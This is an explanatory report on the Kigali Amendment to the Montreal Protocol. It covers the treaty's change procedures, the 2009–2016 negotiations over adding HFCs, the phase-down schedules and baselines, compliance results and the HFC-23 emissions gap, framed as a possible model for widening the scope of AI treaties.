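# The Kigali Amendment as a Model for Widening the Scope of AI Treaties

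## The ozone treaty and its rules for change

The Kigali Amendment is a 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty through which governments have phased out almost all of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It commits countries to step-by-step cuts in their production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These refrigerants do not deplete ozone, but they can warm the climate thousands of times more than the same mass of carbon dioxide. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties (the states that have joined it, plus the European Union) had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

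Kigali is of interest for AI governance because governments extended a treaty against one harm to cover another, keeping the same meetings, experts and fund. Drafters of an AI agreement have reason to want that option, since the technology may produce dangers that the first text does not list. Whether the option exists depends a good deal on the treaty's rules for changing it and on the institutions built around it by the time the new harm appears.

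### From general duties to binding limits

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. S. Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, were destroying ozone in the upper atmosphere. CFCs are stable enough to rise there intact. Ultraviolet radiation then breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which reacts with ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms plants and marine life. This was still a hypothesis in 1974, because nobody had yet observed the process outside a laboratory, or any damage from it (du Toit, 2024, *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*).

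Governments began discussing a convention in 1981 but could not agree on controls, so in Vienna in March 1985 they settled for a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves specific duties to later protocols. The text, which appears in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2019), obliges parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm from changes to the ozone layer, to cooperate in research and monitoring, and to share information. It limits no chemical, but its definition of "adverse effects" includes changes in climate, wording that became useful when HFCs came up decades later. Some countries wanted more and, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), proposed a companion resolution calling for talks on a protocol.

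That same year British scientists reported a steep springtime fall in ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and set numerical limits. At first it covered only CFCs and halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. It froze CFC consumption at the 1986 level and then required a cut to half that level by 1999.

The limits apply to the chemicals a country produces and consumes, not to those that escape into the air. The Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Production excludes whatever a party destroys by approved methods or uses as raw material for other chemicals. A government can compile these figures from factory and customs records, whereas measuring leaks would require tracking every refrigerator in the country.

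Some chemicals destroy more ozone than others, so each party multiplies its tonnage of a substance by that substance's ozone-depleting potential, which measures how much ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-113 has a potential of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of it count as 80. The party then adds up the results for all the substances in the group. Because the cap applies to this total, a country can choose which chemicals to cut first.

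### How the replacements became a climate problem

Industry gradually replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). Most of these break down in the lower atmosphere, before they can reach the ozone layer, but they still contain chlorine. HCFC-22, for example, has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, about one-eighteenth that of CFC-12. The parties brought HCFCs under control in 1992, and manufacturers then switched to HFCs, which contain no chlorine and have an ozone-depleting potential of zero.

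So each substitution was better for the ozone layer, but according to du Toit, HFC consumption grew from almost nothing in 1990 to the equivalent of more than 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2010. It was still growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the UN office that services the treaty. The Secretariat attributes this growth mainly to the replacement of CFCs and HCFCs under the Protocol itself and to the steady rise in the number of cooling appliances. It projects that without Kigali, annual HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050, from 1.45 to 4.26 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

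CO2-equivalent is the mass of a gas multiplied by its global warming potential, which is its warming effect (here over 100 years) relative to the same mass of carbon dioxide. The amendment's text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), assigns a potential of 1,430 to HFC-134a, a coolant in car air conditioners and domestic refrigerators. For a country that consumes 100 tonnes of it in a year:

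100 tonnes × 1,430 = 143,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent

The same tonnage of HFC-32, with a potential of 675, comes to 67,500. A country can therefore meet its limit partly by switching gases, without reducing cooling. These potentials are legal conventions as well as measurements. Du Toit gives a more recent scientific figure of 1,360 for HFC-134a, but parties keep using 1,430 until they vote to change it.

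The ozone treaty removed a large source of warming by getting rid of CFCs. In the same tables, CFC-12 has a warming potential of 10,900, more than seven times that of HFC-134a. But the Protocol set no limit on HFCs, and their growth threatened to offset part of that gain. Some HFCs are also worse for the climate than the HCFCs that came before them. HCFC-22 has a warming potential of 1,810, compared with 3,500 for HFC-125 and 4,470 for HFC-143a, two of the most abundant HFCs.

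### The standing machinery

In 2009, when countries first proposed adding HFCs, the Protocol had been in force for twenty years and already had institutions that a new agreement would have had to build. The parties meet every year. At their thirty-eighth meeting, held in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, they adopted 22 decisions, including the next three-year budget for the treaty's fund, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

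Expert panels supply the evidence for those meetings. Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years and to convene the experts at least a year before each assessment. Three panels now do this work:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the chemistry of the atmosphere.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what ozone loss does to people and ecosystems.
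- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers substitutes and alternative technologies.

According to the Stimson Center, panel members present options but do not advise on policy, and they do not represent governments or companies. The panels' subject matter has widened with the treaty's. The scientific panel's latest report, WMO/UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), includes trends in HFCs and the effects of injecting aerosols into the stratosphere. Each party must also report its production, imports and exports of every controlled substance to the Secretariat within nine months of the end of the year, and the parties use these figures to check compliance.

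The Protocol gives special terms to developing countries that qualify as Article 5 parties. A developing country qualifies if its annual consumption of the original CFCs and halons was below 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined, or fell below that level before 1999. These countries could delay compliance with the early controls by ten years, and they have later deadlines for the controls that followed. Since 1990 the Protocol has also provided for a Multilateral Fund, financed by the other parties, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra cost of converting a factory to a different chemical. Seven Article 5 parties and seven others sit on the committee that runs the fund. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other side. Du Toit credits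 the fund with bringing China, India and Brazil into the Protocol, and after them almost every other developing country.

The Protocol also penalizes countries for staying out. Article 4 bars parties from trading controlled substances with any state that is not a party, unless a Meeting of the Parties finds that the state complies with the controls anyway. The article defines "State not party" substance by substance, so even a country that has belonged to the Protocol since 1987 counts as an outsider for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A country that refuses an amendment can therefore lose its trade in the new substances. For HFCs, this ban starts in 2033.

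### Two routes for change

The Protocol distinguishes between adjustments, which change the controls on substances already in the treaty's annexes, and amendments, which change the treaty itself, for example by adding a class of substances. Under the Protocol, both should be based on the panels' assessments, but they follow different procedures.

| | Adjustment (Protocol, Article 2(9)) | Amendment (Protocol, Article 2(10); Convention, Article 9) |
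|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Limits and dates for listed substances; their ozone-depleting and warming potentials | Any part of the treaty, including the list of substances |
| Who proposes | The article names no particular proposer | Any party |
| Notice | The Secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting | The same |
| Vote | Consensus if possible; as a last resort, two-thirds of parties present and voting, including a majority of Article 5 parties and a majority of the others | Consensus if possible; as a last resort, two-thirds of parties present and voting |
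| Whom it binds | All parties | Only the parties that ratify it |
| When it takes effect | Six months after the depositary (the UN Secretary-General) circulates the decision, unless the decision provides otherwise | Ninety days after two-thirds of the parties have ratified, unless the protocol provides otherwise; for later ratifiers, ninety days after they deposit their papers |

On paper, an adjustment is harder to adopt than an amendment because it needs a majority in both groups of countries. The likely reason is that a government has to comply with an adjustment even if it voted against it, so each group needs some protection against the other. Governments that lose a vote on an amendment can decline to ratify it.

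UN notices to the parties show how the two routes work. Most of the adjustments adopted at the 1995 meeting in Vienna took effect "for all Parties" on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). At the 1997 meeting in Montreal, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The United Nations announced that the adjustments would enter into force in six months, while the amendment had to wait for governments to ratify it.

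That wait can be long because ratification often requires approval from a national legislature. Kigali's drafters shortened it by setting the amendment to take effect on 1 January 2019, provided that 20 parties had ratified it. The Convention's default of two-thirds would have meant 132 ratifications at today's membership, and only about 65 countries had ratified by the end of 2018. The low threshold allowed the amendment to take effect on time, but with only a minority of the parties. The drafters also required any country ratifying Kigali to have ratified the previous amendment, from 1999, or to do so at the same time.

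Tightening the CFC limits required only adjustments, which no country had to ratify. CFCs had been in the Protocol's first annex since 1987 with a limit already attached, so the parties only had to change percentages and dates. They agreed a first set of adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and it was in force by 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Within a few years, adjustments had replaced the original target for developed countries, a halving by 1999, with a complete phase-out by 1996.

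The Article 2(9) procedure did not cover HFCs. It applies to "controlled substances", which the Protocol defines as the chemicals in its annexes, and the annexes did not include HFCs before 2016. To add them, the Kigali negotiators had to write a new annex listing the gases and a new article setting the limits, then revise the articles on trade, licensing, reporting and finance to account for both.

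Once a country has ratified the Kigali Amendment, its HFC limits can be adjusted under the same procedure as its other limits. The schedule for Article 5 parties is expressly subject to later adjustment. A government that ratifies therefore accepts both the cuts in the text and the possibility that a future vote will deepen them over its objection. A country that has not ratified has no HFC limits to adjust.

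The parties had amended the Protocol four times before Kigali, each time to address ozone-depleting substances. The London (1990), Copenhagen (1992) and Beijing (1999) amendments added more of these substances to the treaty, and the Montreal amendment (1997) added a licensing system for trade in them. The Ozone Secretariat notes that HFCs were the first chemicals in the treaty that do not themselves deplete ozone. For years, several large developing countries argued that this put HFCs outside the treaty's scope.

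## Getting a new harm admitted: the HFC negotiation, 2009 to 2016

The parties took seven years to add HFCs to the Protocol. They spent most of that time arguing about whether to negotiate, and began to bargain over dates and amounts only in 2016.

### Which treaty should cover HFCs

In 2009 the opponents included China, India, Malaysia and the Dominican Republic, according to du Toit, and in 2010 Argentina, Brazil and Cuba also objected. They mainly questioned whether the Montreal Protocol had any authority over HFCs, which do not deplete ozone and were already listed in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The choice of treaty mattered because Kyoto set emission limits only for developed countries, whereas the Montreal Protocol also binds developing countries to cuts, on later dates. The opponents added that the Montreal Protocol's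 funds were limited and that parties should first sort out the HCFC phase-out. They also wanted to wait until climate negotiators had decided whether Kyoto's next round would cover HFCs.

Some of these countries were also earning money from the existing arrangement. Factories that make HCFC-22 produce HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, as a by-product. Under Kyoto, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying it. Du Toit calls this a "perverse incentive" to produce more of the gas in order to destroy it. China and India were major producers of HCFC-22. The European Union banned these credits from its carbon market in 2013.

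The supporters included Micronesia, the United States, Canada, Mexico, Kenya, the Philippines and Tuvalu, which spoke for the Pacific islands. They argued that the parties had a legal and moral responsibility for HFCs and that acting on it would not reduce anyone's duties under the UNFCCC. The legal argument relied on the Vienna Convention's duty to prevent "adverse effects", which include changes in climate.

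That wording only partly supports the case. The duty concerns the effects of activities that "modify or are likely to modify the ozone layer", and filling an air conditioner with an HFC is not obviously one of them. Supporters could answer that the Protocol's own controls had created the market for HFCs, so their warming was a side effect of protecting ozone. There is also an indirect physical link, because greenhouse gases cool the stratosphere, which encourages the clouds that play a critical part in forming the ozone hole. The Ozone Secretariat relies on this link when it justifies Kigali by citing changes in climate "that affect the ozone layer". But carbon dioxide has the same effect, so on that reading the ozone treaty could cover almost any greenhouse gas. The argument that the Protocol itself helped spread HFCs is narrower and would have worried reluctant governments less.

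No court or committee ruled on the question. The parties to a treaty can amend it to cover whatever they agree on, so the objection stopped mattering once the objectors consented. At Kigali, the United States proposed a line for the preamble about the climate effects of replacing ozone-depleting substances, but withdrew it after other delegations raised questions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, records the exchange in its summary, *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016).

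Saudi Arabia wanted the text to mention the UNFCCC, and India wanted it to say that the amendment created no extra obligations under the Kyoto Protocol. The parties adopted Article III, which states that the amendment is not intended to exempt HFCs from commitments under either agreement. No party therefore had to concede that HFCs had moved from the climate treaties to the Montreal Protocol. Countries still account for HFC emissions under the climate treaties while they limit production and consumption under the Montreal Protocol.

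### Six years to open talks

Micronesia and Mauritius submitted the first proposal in 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted a joint one in 2010, alongside a new version from Micronesia. The parties discussed HFC proposals at every annual meeting that followed but reached no agreement.

For several years, the opponents resisted mainly by stopping the full meeting from setting up a contact group, the working group in which parties to the Protocol usually negotiate. The supporters could in theory have outvoted them, but the objectors could then have declined to ratify, and they included China and India, two of the countries whose participation mattered most.

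In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands in California and agreed to use the Montreal Protocol's institutions to phase down HFCs, which meant cutting them in steps to a low level without ending their use. Emissions accounting would stay with the climate treaties, and the parties wrote the same division into the amendment three years later. In September the two leaders endorsed a contact group to hold formal talks. The parties' meeting in Bangkok that October nevertheless ended with no decision on setting one up, as Down To Earth's *No decision taken on setting up contact group* reported. India and several Gulf states had not changed their positions as China had.

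India moved more gradually. In September 2014 Narendra Modi joined Obama in a statement that accepted a role for the Montreal Protocol's institutions, and in April 2015 India submitted its own amendment proposal. Its lenient terms would have let developing countries' HFC use keep growing until 2031. India's reasons are not fully clear, but one advantage was that other governments now had to bargain over its terms, whereas continued opposition might have left the drafting to them. The European Union also submitted a proposal that month, which made four alongside those from India, the North American countries and the island states.

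Also in April 2015, the parties agreed to informally study "the feasibility and ways of managing HFCs", a phrase that avoided the word "amendment". They met in Paris in July but ran out of time before they could agree on a contact group. *Global HFC phasedown progresses in Dubai* (2015), an article from VASA, an Australasian trade association for vehicle air conditioning, reports that the main objectors gave way when the meeting resumed in Dubai in late October.

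A few days later the parties adopted the Dubai Pathway (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXVII/1*). They agreed to "work within the Montreal Protocol to an HFC amendment in 2016", which in practice settled the choice of treaty. They also attached a list of 19 challenges, including funding, the safety of substitutes, technology transfer and performance in hot climates. The contact group had to find solutions to the main concerns before it could discuss the four proposals.

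The decision already contained some of the answers that developing countries wanted:

- The Multilateral Fund would remain the source of finance, and developed countries would pay in more if the parties agreed on obligations.
- Each Article 5 party could choose which sectors to tackle and which technologies to use.
- Factories that had already switched to HFCs under the Protocol could receive funding to convert again.
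- Countries with very high temperatures needed an exemption.

All of this was provisional, because the parties had also agreed that no part of the deal would be final until they had agreed on every part. A reluctant government could therefore join the talks and learn what it would receive before it accepted any limit.

### Vienna: money before dates

The parties kept to that order in 2016. In Geneva in April they agreed in principle on the exemption for hot countries, where governments doubted that alternatives to HFCs would work well enough. It would cover listed types of equipment in countries that had averaged at least two months a year, over ten years, with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C. Iran, which had missed the Geneva meeting, later asked about reopening the question, but the parties left the agreement unchanged.

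Negotiators turned next to finance, in Vienna in July. "Finance is the lynchpin," the head of the Ozone Secretariat, Tina Birmpili, told delegates, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP 3)* (2016). Early on 17 July, they agreed on the main kinds of cost that the Fund would cover, including patents, which particularly concerned India. A few days later the US secretary of state, John Kerry, said that countries representing about 75 per cent of the Fund's donor base had promised additional money. Russia replied that HFCs fell outside the mandates of both the Protocol and the Fund, so any contribution for them had to be voluntary.

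The dates were harder to agree on. Each country needed a baseline, the quantity from which its required reductions are calculated, and Article 5 parties also needed a freeze year, after which their consumption could not exceed the baseline. A country whose HFC use is growing benefits from later baseline years because they give it a higher limit. The table shows countries' positions after Vienna, as recorded in the Council of the European Union's *28th Meeting of the Parties (MOP 28) to the Montreal Protocol* (2016), and the freeze years the same countries accepted in Kigali.

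| Developing countries | Baseline years sought in July | Freeze sought in July | Freeze accepted in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Group, Pacific islands, 14 Latin American and Caribbean countries | 2017–2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Argentina, Cuba, English-speaking Caribbean | 2021–2023 | 2025 | 2024 |
| China | 2019–2025 | 2025–2026 | 2024 |
| Pakistan | 2019–2025 | 2025–2026 | 2028 |
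| Gulf Cooperation Council | 2024–2026 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Iran | 2024–2027 | 2029 | 2028 |
| India | 2028–2030 | 2031 | 2028 |

The widest disagreement was among developing countries. Developed countries, apart from Russia and Belarus, had already agreed on a common position for their own HFC cuts, starting with 10 per cent in 2019. More than 100 parties backed a 2021 freeze for developing countries.

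China, India and Pakistan said that limits must not hold back developing countries' growth. Mexico replied that a late schedule would harm those countries more, because they would fall behind on technology and wait longer for funding. Switzerland warned that developing countries' manufacturers might have to choose between losing export markets and converting without help.

The Protocol's technology and economics panel later estimated what each proposal would achieve in developing countries by 2050. The North American schedule would avoid about 76 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent and cost the Fund $3.4 billion to $5.3 billion. India's would avoid 26 billion tonnes and cost $9.3 billion to $14.2 billion. India's later schedule offered about a third of the benefit at nearly three times the cost because more factories would adopt HFCs before having to give them up. The cost estimates covered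 converting factories but not items such as training and project preparation, and Saudi Arabia and several others asked for a full accounting.

### The final night in Kigali

The parties met again on 10 October 2016, in Kigali. The next day Kuwait, speaking for the Article 5 parties, proposed two sets of baseline years, 2020 to 2022 and 2024 to 2026, to replace the six positions from Vienna. Canada objected that it could not judge the effect on the climate without knowing which countries would choose the later set. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that by the night of 13 October the contact group had adjourned without addressing major issues, and many delegates had lost hope.

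More than 40 ministers were present, so negotiators could not stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. High-level meetings between pairs of delegations on Friday morning, and a small group that evening, produced a package of baselines, freeze dates and cuts. The full meeting began reading the legal text at 1 a.m. on Saturday and adopted the amendment at 6:54 a.m.

Compared with their July positions, the countries at the two extremes gave up the most. The African, Pacific and like-minded Latin American countries accepted a freeze three years later than they had asked for, to limit the developing countries to two groups. India accepted a freeze three years earlier than it had sought, and baseline years four years earlier. China accepted a freeze one or two years earlier than it had sought. The Gulf states got the baseline years and freeze date they had requested, and Pakistan got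 a later freeze than it had sought. Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia still preferred a freeze in 2025 to one in 2024, but they had this recorded in the meeting report rather than block the deal.

Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, which count as developed countries under the Protocol, had obtained a more generous baseline and smaller first cuts. On the last morning, a Saturday, Russia nevertheless asked for a sentence in the treaty making contributions for HFC work voluntary. The EU refused, saying that extra funding had been a condition of agreement for many parties. The five countries then withdrew the request in return for a statement in the meeting report, in which they repeated that HFCs were outside the Protocol's mandate. By then, no country was using that objection to stop the amendment.

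### Why the parties agreed in 2016

Du Toit finds no single cause for the agreement. Having substitutes clearly mattered, because governments would hardly have limited HFCs without another way to keep food and buildings cool. But substitutes were not ready for every use. For example, the technology panel told delegates in Kigali that manufacturers could not yet avoid HFCs entirely in medical inhalers. A phase-down can work despite such gaps because it allows some HFC use to continue.

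Some producers also stood to gain. *World could agree to HFC phase down in 2016* (2015), an article in the US trade publication PHCPPros, quoted the head of an industry association whose members include refrigerant producers and equipment manufacturers. He said they were already researching alternatives. Companies that have made such investments benefit when a treaty enlarges the market for alternatives. The shift to alternatives met resistance in developing countries because foreign companies held patents on some of the new refrigerants. The parties eased that concern by making patent and royalty costs eligible for funding.

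Diplomacy by heads of government helped persuade China and India, but slowly. More than two years passed between the Sunnylands summit and the contact group. Leaders' statements had more effect when they came with money. In June 2016 the United States and India said they would work for an amendment that year "with increased financial support from donor countries". In September donor governments and philanthropists offered about $80 million to help countries that acted early.

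Funding is the explanation best supported by the record of the talks. Opponents complained of limited resources in 2010, the parties settled the main funding principles before they discussed dates, and on the last morning the EU defended the funding commitment as essential to the deal.

Delegates gave much of the credit to trust within what they call the "ozone family", though they said so within hours of an all-night success. Trust cannot explain the timing, because much the same community had failed to open formal talks every year from 2009 to 2014. It probably made the promise of money more credible, because the Fund had by then been paying for conversions for 25 years.

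### The comparison with nitrous oxide

Nitrous oxide is a useful test of these explanations because the parties have never limited it, although it depletes ozone. It also warms the climate roughly 270 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. In 2009, A. R. Ravishankara, John Daniel and Robert Portmann calculated in *Science* that nitrous oxide had become the largest ozone-depleting emission from human activity, when each gas is weighted by its ozone-depleting potential. An annex to the Vienna Convention lists it among the substances that may alter the ozone layer. The argument that the Protocol has authority to control nitrous oxide is therefore much stronger than it was for HFCs.

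The Montreal Protocol's institutions were equally available for HFCs and nitrous oxide, and the Kyoto Protocol already covered both, so neither fact explains the different outcomes. The sources of the gases are a more likely reason. About three-quarters of human nitrous oxide emissions come from agriculture, mainly when soil microbes break down fertilizer and manure. Limits on production and consumption would miss these emissions because nobody manufactures or trades the gas that escapes from a field. Governments would have to regulate how farmers use nitrogen, and crops have no substitute for it. No industry stands to profit from a global limit on nitrous oxide the way some refrigerant makers did from the limit on HFCs. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive, but they suggest that a good legal claim and trusted institutions are not enough to bring a new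 harm under a treaty.

The lack of a similar rule for industrial nitrous oxide is harder to explain. Plants that make nitric acid and adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, release the gas at known sites, and operators can install equipment to destroy it. At Kigali the parties agreed to this kind of control for HFC-23, requiring producers to destroy it as far as practicable, even though Belarus doubted that anyone could measure the emissions precisely enough. A rule for acid plants looks technically feasible, but no coalition of governments has pressed for one as persistently as Micronesia and its allies pressed for controls on HFCs.

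## Setting the obligations and making them hold

Kigali sets each country's limits as percentages of that country's baseline. The amendment text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office provides four schedules.

| | Developed countries, main group | Developed countries, special group | Article 5 Group 1 | Article 5 Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All other developed countries | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | All other developing countries, including China | Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
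| Baseline: average HFC use in | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Plus this share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze at baseline | None | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut below baseline | 10% in 2019 | 5% in 2020 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Second | 40% in 2024 | 35% in 2025 | 30% in 2035 | 20% in 2037 |
| Third | 70% in 2029 | 70% in 2029 | 50% in 2040 | 30% in 2042 |
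| Fourth | 80% in 2034 | 80% in 2034 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |
| Fifth | 85% in 2036 | 85% in 2036 | None | None |

Countries that make HFCs must also cut production by the same percentages, from a baseline calculated in the same way. The parties, rather than the text, decide which countries belong to the two smaller groups with easier terms, so the question can reopen when a new country joins. In July 2026 Azerbaijan, which had recently ratified, asked the parties to discuss the special terms for developed countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

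### A worked baseline

The HCFC baseline is the reference quantity from the earlier HCFC controls, converted here to CO2-equivalent. Kigali adds a share of it to each country's HFC baseline because many users of HCFCs were going to switch to HFCs. Without this allowance, a country that gave up HCFCs late would have received a low HFC limit just as its factories and repair shops needed more HFCs. Developing countries were at an earlier stage of the switch, so their allowance is larger.

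Take an invented country that averages 10 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent of HFCs in its baseline years and has an HCFC baseline of 4 million. As an Article 5 Group 1 party, it would have these limits:

Baseline: 10 + 0.65 × 4 = 12.6 million tonnes
Limit from 2045: 0.20 × 12.6 = 2.52 million tonnes

With the same figures, the main developed-country formula gives:

Baseline: 10 + 0.15 × 4 = 10.6 million tonnes
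Limit from 2036: 0.15 × 10.6 = 1.59 million tonnes

The early limits differ more. The developed country may consume 9.54 million tonnes in 2019, which is less than it used to consume. The developing country can increase its HFC use by 26 per cent before it reaches the freeze, and the 2029 cut lowers its limit only to 11.34 million. Its limit does not fall below 10 million until 2035. HFCs that replace HCFCs will use up some of this extra allowance, but the country keeps all of it even if it replaces its HCFCs with something else.

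### Why hot countries got different terms

According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), Group 2 got later dates because some alternative refrigerants worked less well in high heat and better ones would take time to develop. An air conditioner has to release heat outdoors, which takes more work as the outside air gets hotter, and some refrigerants perform poorly in those conditions. Carbon dioxide, for example, cannot condense above about 31°C, so systems that use it lose efficiency on hot days. A less efficient substitute could also have harmed the climate, because many cooling systems cause more emissions through the electricity they use than through the refrigerant they leak.

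Heat only partly explains who is in Group 2. Several extremely hot countries in the Sahel are in Group 1, while most Group 2 members held out for later dates in the 2016 talks. Group 2's schedule also leaves most of the reduction to the end. Its members may consume 70 per cent of their baseline in 2046 but only 15 per cent in 2047.

The high-temperature exemption is a separate provision. It depends on temperature criteria that the parties agreed on in 2016. It applies to the schedules of both Article 5 groups, so a hot country in Group 1 can use it too. HFCs covered by the exemption do not count towards the country's limit.

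### Baseline years that had not happened yet

When the parties met in Kigali, the developed countries' baseline years had already passed, so nobody could change those baselines. The developing countries' baseline years were still four to ten years away, which gave those countries a reason to use more HFCs during them.

If the invented country had consumed an extra million tonnes in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022, its baseline would have risen by a million tonnes. Its limits for 2024 to 2044 would have risen by 16.4 million tonnes in total, or more than five tonnes for each extra tonne consumed.

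The parties dealt with part of this problem in a decision they adopted alongside the amendment. It denies conversion funding to manufacturing capacity that companies installed after 1 January 2020 in Group 1 countries, or after 1 January 2024 in Group 2. A company that built an HFC production line to raise its country's baseline would later have to replace the line at its own expense. The rule does not discourage traders from stockpiling gas.

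It is hard to tell how much of this happened. The Ozone Secretariat reports that developing countries' HFC consumption peaked in 2022, the last baseline year for Group 1, and then fell. Stockpiling would produce that pattern, but so could a recovery from the pandemic. The pandemic disrupted the baseline years enough that the parties adopted a decision in 2023 on its effects on certain countries' baselines.

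Whatever the cause, many countries can still increase their HFC consumption. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found that 82 per cent of the national HFC plans approved so far let consumption keep rising until at least 2029, despite the 2024 freeze. Group 2's baseline period runs through 2026, and its members will report their last baseline figures in 2027.

### What holds countries to the limits

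Kigali took effect in January 2019, more than a year after it passed its threshold of 20 ratifications. Each party had to set up a licensing system for imports and exports of HFCs, including used and recycled gas, within three months of being bound. Developing countries that were not ready could wait until 2021. Licences allow a government to keep imports within its limit and help customs officers recognize illegal shipments.

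If a party's annual figures show a possible breach, the Implementation Committee, a group of parties, examines the case and recommends how the party can return to compliance. The parties can also suspend a country's trading rights. They did so for the first time in November 2025, when they barred trade in HCFCs between North Korea and the other parties. At the same meeting they failed to agree on the committee's membership, which they settled only in July 2026.

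By October 2026 the Multilateral Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 developing countries, worth $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat. These plans help countries regulate HFC trade and train customs officers and technicians, so the money also builds the administration that the treaty relies on.

The amendment bans HFC trade with countries outside it from 2033. The drafters made this ban conditional on 70 ratifications, a higher threshold than for the rest of the amendment, probably because a ban among only 20 countries would have hurt those inside more than those outside. Now that most parties have ratified, the ban would hurt those outside more. No major HFC producer remains outside, so a country that stays out would lose nearly all its legal supply.

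The ban also matters to exporters. Rabe (2026), in *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, reports that US industry wants to avoid losing access to foreign markets under Kigali. But most countries ratified many years before the ban could affect them, so the ban is unlikely to have been their only reason for ratifying.

### Results by late 2026

The number of ratifications rose from 173 in July 2026 to 176 in mid-November. According to allAfrica, the 22 parties that have not ratified include three of the ten Group 2 countries (Iran, Iraq and Qatar), as well as Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Ukraine. More than 92 per cent of the world's population lives in countries that have ratified.

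Compliance with the first limits has been high. The Ozone Secretariat reported in its July draft that all developed countries but one had met their first targets, including the 40 per cent cut due in 2024. Almost all Group 1 developing countries had met the 2024 freeze. A few found errors in their baseline data and asked for corrections.

EIA (2025) gives a less favourable count, in which 14 of the 122 countries with usable data reported HFC consumption above their baseline. Some of the 14 may have broken no rule, because the count uses figures from 2023 or 2024 and the freeze did not apply in 2023. Eight of them already had approved plans from the Fund, which suggests that a funded plan does not guarantee that a country keeps to its limit.

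World production and consumption of HFCs both peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, when the limit for the main group of developed countries dropped from 90 to 60 per cent of baseline. The amendment does not account for the whole decline. The European Union had begun restricting HFCs long before it, and according to Rabe cut them by more than 40 per cent between 2015 and 2023. Emissions will take longer to fall than consumption, because refrigerators and air conditioners already in use keep leaking for years.

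The Ozone Secretariat projects that the agreed schedule will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions by 2050 and avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) projects 0.3 to 0.5°C of avoided warming by 2100. Most of the projected reduction in warming therefore comes after 2050.

These projections assume that countries comply fully for decades and that, as the Secretariat projects, HFC emissions would otherwise have almost tripled. If domestic laws such as the EU's would have held emissions down anyway, Kigali's contribution is smaller. At the November 2026 meeting, the head of the Secretariat, Meg Seki, spoke of avoiding up to 1°C of warming by the end of the century. That figure includes warming avoided through more efficient cooling equipment, which the amendment encourages but does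 not require.

### The gap in HFC-23

HFC-23 has a warming potential of 14,800, the highest of any HFC the amendment lists. The duty to destroy it "to the extent practicable" took effect in 2020. Governments must also report emissions from each factory, including leaks and gas released through vents.

Researchers can check these reports by measuring how much HFC-23 is in the atmosphere and calculating how much must have entered it. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) puts global emissions at 14,000 tonnes in 2023, give or take 900. That was less than the peak of 17,300 tonnes in 2019, but five times what countries had reported for 2021. It is equivalent to about 207 million tonnes of carbon dioxide:

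14,000 tonnes × 14,800 = 207 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent

Atmospheric measurements are good evidence that the reports are incomplete, but a global total does not show which factories are responsible. Identifying them would take more monitoring stations close to the sources. In November 2026 the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but reached no decision. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that possible host countries worried about legal liability and control over their data. For HFC-23, the parties encouraged governments to voluntarily share emission estimates based on observations and asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

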